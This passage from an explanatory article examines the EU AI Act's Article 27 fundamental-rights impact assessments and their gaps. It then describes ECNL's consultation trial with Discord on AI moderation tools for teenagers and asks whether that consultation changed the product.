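
- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

It then has to notify the regulator of the results, and update the assessment when something important changes.

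Suppose a city wants to use software to flag welfare claims for investigation. In its impact assessment, it might write that the software could wrongly flag migrants more often than other claimants, that a caseworker will review every flag, and that claimants can appeal. ECNL objects that the city could still go ahead. Article 27 requires the city to plan for what happens after any harm, but does not clearly require it to prevent the harm or decide whether the harm is acceptable. Discrimination would remain illegal under other EU law, but somebody would have to prove it, probably in court.

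The city would not have to consult claimants either, because negotiators removed the duty to consult outsiders from the final text. The preamble, which is not binding, suggests that deployers could involve affected groups and independent experts "where appropriate". This is a serious gap, because claimants would know about problems that a caseworker may miss, such as people with two surnames being flagged repeatedly.

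ECNL's last objection is to the secrecy allowed to police and migration authorities. Most public bodies have to publish a summary of the assessment, but these authorities only enter theirs in a non-public database, even though their mistakes can lead to arrest or deportation. Some secrecy about live investigations is reasonable, but it's difficult to see why the public shouldn't even know that a police force uses a certain kind of system.

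### Where the Act stands in late 2026

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, so ECNL could accuse Hungary of breaking one. Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package known as the digital omnibus, which would postpone these duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing, welfare and credit scoring. On that timetable, the city in the example could start using its software in late 2026 without an Article 27 assessment. The EU's large migration databases have until 2030 to comply.

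The EU's General Data Protection Regulation fills some of the gap. It already requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It also requires organisations to seek the views of those affected, though again only "where appropriate".

### How an assessment with consultation works

To address weak consultation, ECNL developed its Framework for Meaningful Engagement with the consultancy Society Inside, after consulting nearly 300 people. The framework's three parts are a shared purpose, a trustworthy process, and visible impact. ECNL tested it with Discord, which is popular with gamers, on AI tools against the bullying and harassment of teenagers. The project was a trial of consultation rather than a complete human rights impact assessment, but it illustrates well how consultation works in one.

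1. The company and its partner agree on what they are assessing. ECNL (2023) first announced a project on the use of LLMs in child safety, user education and moderation. It ended up covering older kinds of machine learning as well, with a focus on abuse and harassment.
2. They work out whom the system could affect and who understands the problem. Here that meant teenagers, casual players, people who had experienced online harm, human rights advocates and AI researchers.
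3. They consult these people, ideally before anyone has built the product. Wisniak told Hendrix that Discord did so at the idea stage, asking whether AI should nudge users, remove their messages or do neither.
4. They judge how serious each possible harm is. Under the UN Guiding Principles, this depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. Hiding a friendly insult between teammates is a small harm, for instance, but missing a campaign of threats against one child may be a grave one.
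5. The company decides what to change, then tells the people it consulted what it did with their advice.
6. It repeats the process as the product develops, because people use the finished product in ways that nobody predicted.

The consultations ran from June 2024 to February 2025. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) describes sessions with technical experts in Amsterdam, advocates from the Global Majority (roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) in Lisbon, and AI and moderation specialists at Discord's headquarters in San Francisco. An online consultation with young people followed, then a session in Taipei with experts from the Asia-Pacific. ECNL dealt with Discord's engineers, lawyers and product staff as well as its policy team, which led to franker conversations about what was technically possible.

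Participants told Discord about kinds of communication that a general-purpose moderation model might well misjudge. In *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, the company reports that what looks like aggression to an outsider may be how a team bonds, while subtle harassment goes undetected. Teenagers said their slang changes weekly and that sarcasm can reverse a message's meaning. Discord concluded that it needed to keep updating its training data and testing its models against new ways of talking.

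### Whether consultation changes anything

One objection is that a company can listen, publish a blog post and change nothing. Governments can do the same, as the UN meeting in India showed. Just Security's *UN Counterterrorism and Technology* says that the committee heard from civil society, but its final declaration reflected little of what they said, and officials had written most of it in advance.

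The Discord project was better timed because it started before the design was fixed. But there is little evidence that it changed anything, as neither ECNL's account nor Discord's identifies a feature that the company added, changed or dropped. ECNL says its input influenced "multiple product areas" but does not name one. Discord says it is reviewing the findings and looking for ways to use them. It also created an AI safety team within its policy department in 2024, but does not say the consultation was the reason.

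The exercise may still have been more than cosmetic. Advice at the idea stage is difficult to trace in a finished product, and some of the best results may be bad ideas that nobody pursued. But by the standard of visible impact in ECNL's own framework, the project had not yet succeeded when the two organisations wrote about it. ECNL still planned to tell participants about the outcome and to watch what Discord did with their advice.

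ECNL acknowledges that it could make recommendations but had no power over decisions, and that it depended on Discord for resources. It took no funding from the company. The Mott Foundation and the Omidyar Network paid for its work, while Discord covered direct costs such as travel, venues and payments to participants. This protects ECNL's independence to some extent, but Discord can associate its products with a respected human rights group whether or not the company follows ECNL's advice.

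ECNL says it cannot work with many AI developers because it believes they could not or would not consult people meaningfully. Voluntary projects will therefore tend to reach the companies that need them least.

The mandatory assessments that Wisniak recommends, before release and throughout a system's use, would cover companies unwilling to assess their systems voluntarily. But as Article 27 shows, a company or public body can fulfil a legal duty to assess without changing its plans. A modest improvement would be to make organisations publish the main recommendations they received and say which they rejected and why. They could still ignore advice, but regulators, journalists and courts could see that they had been warned.
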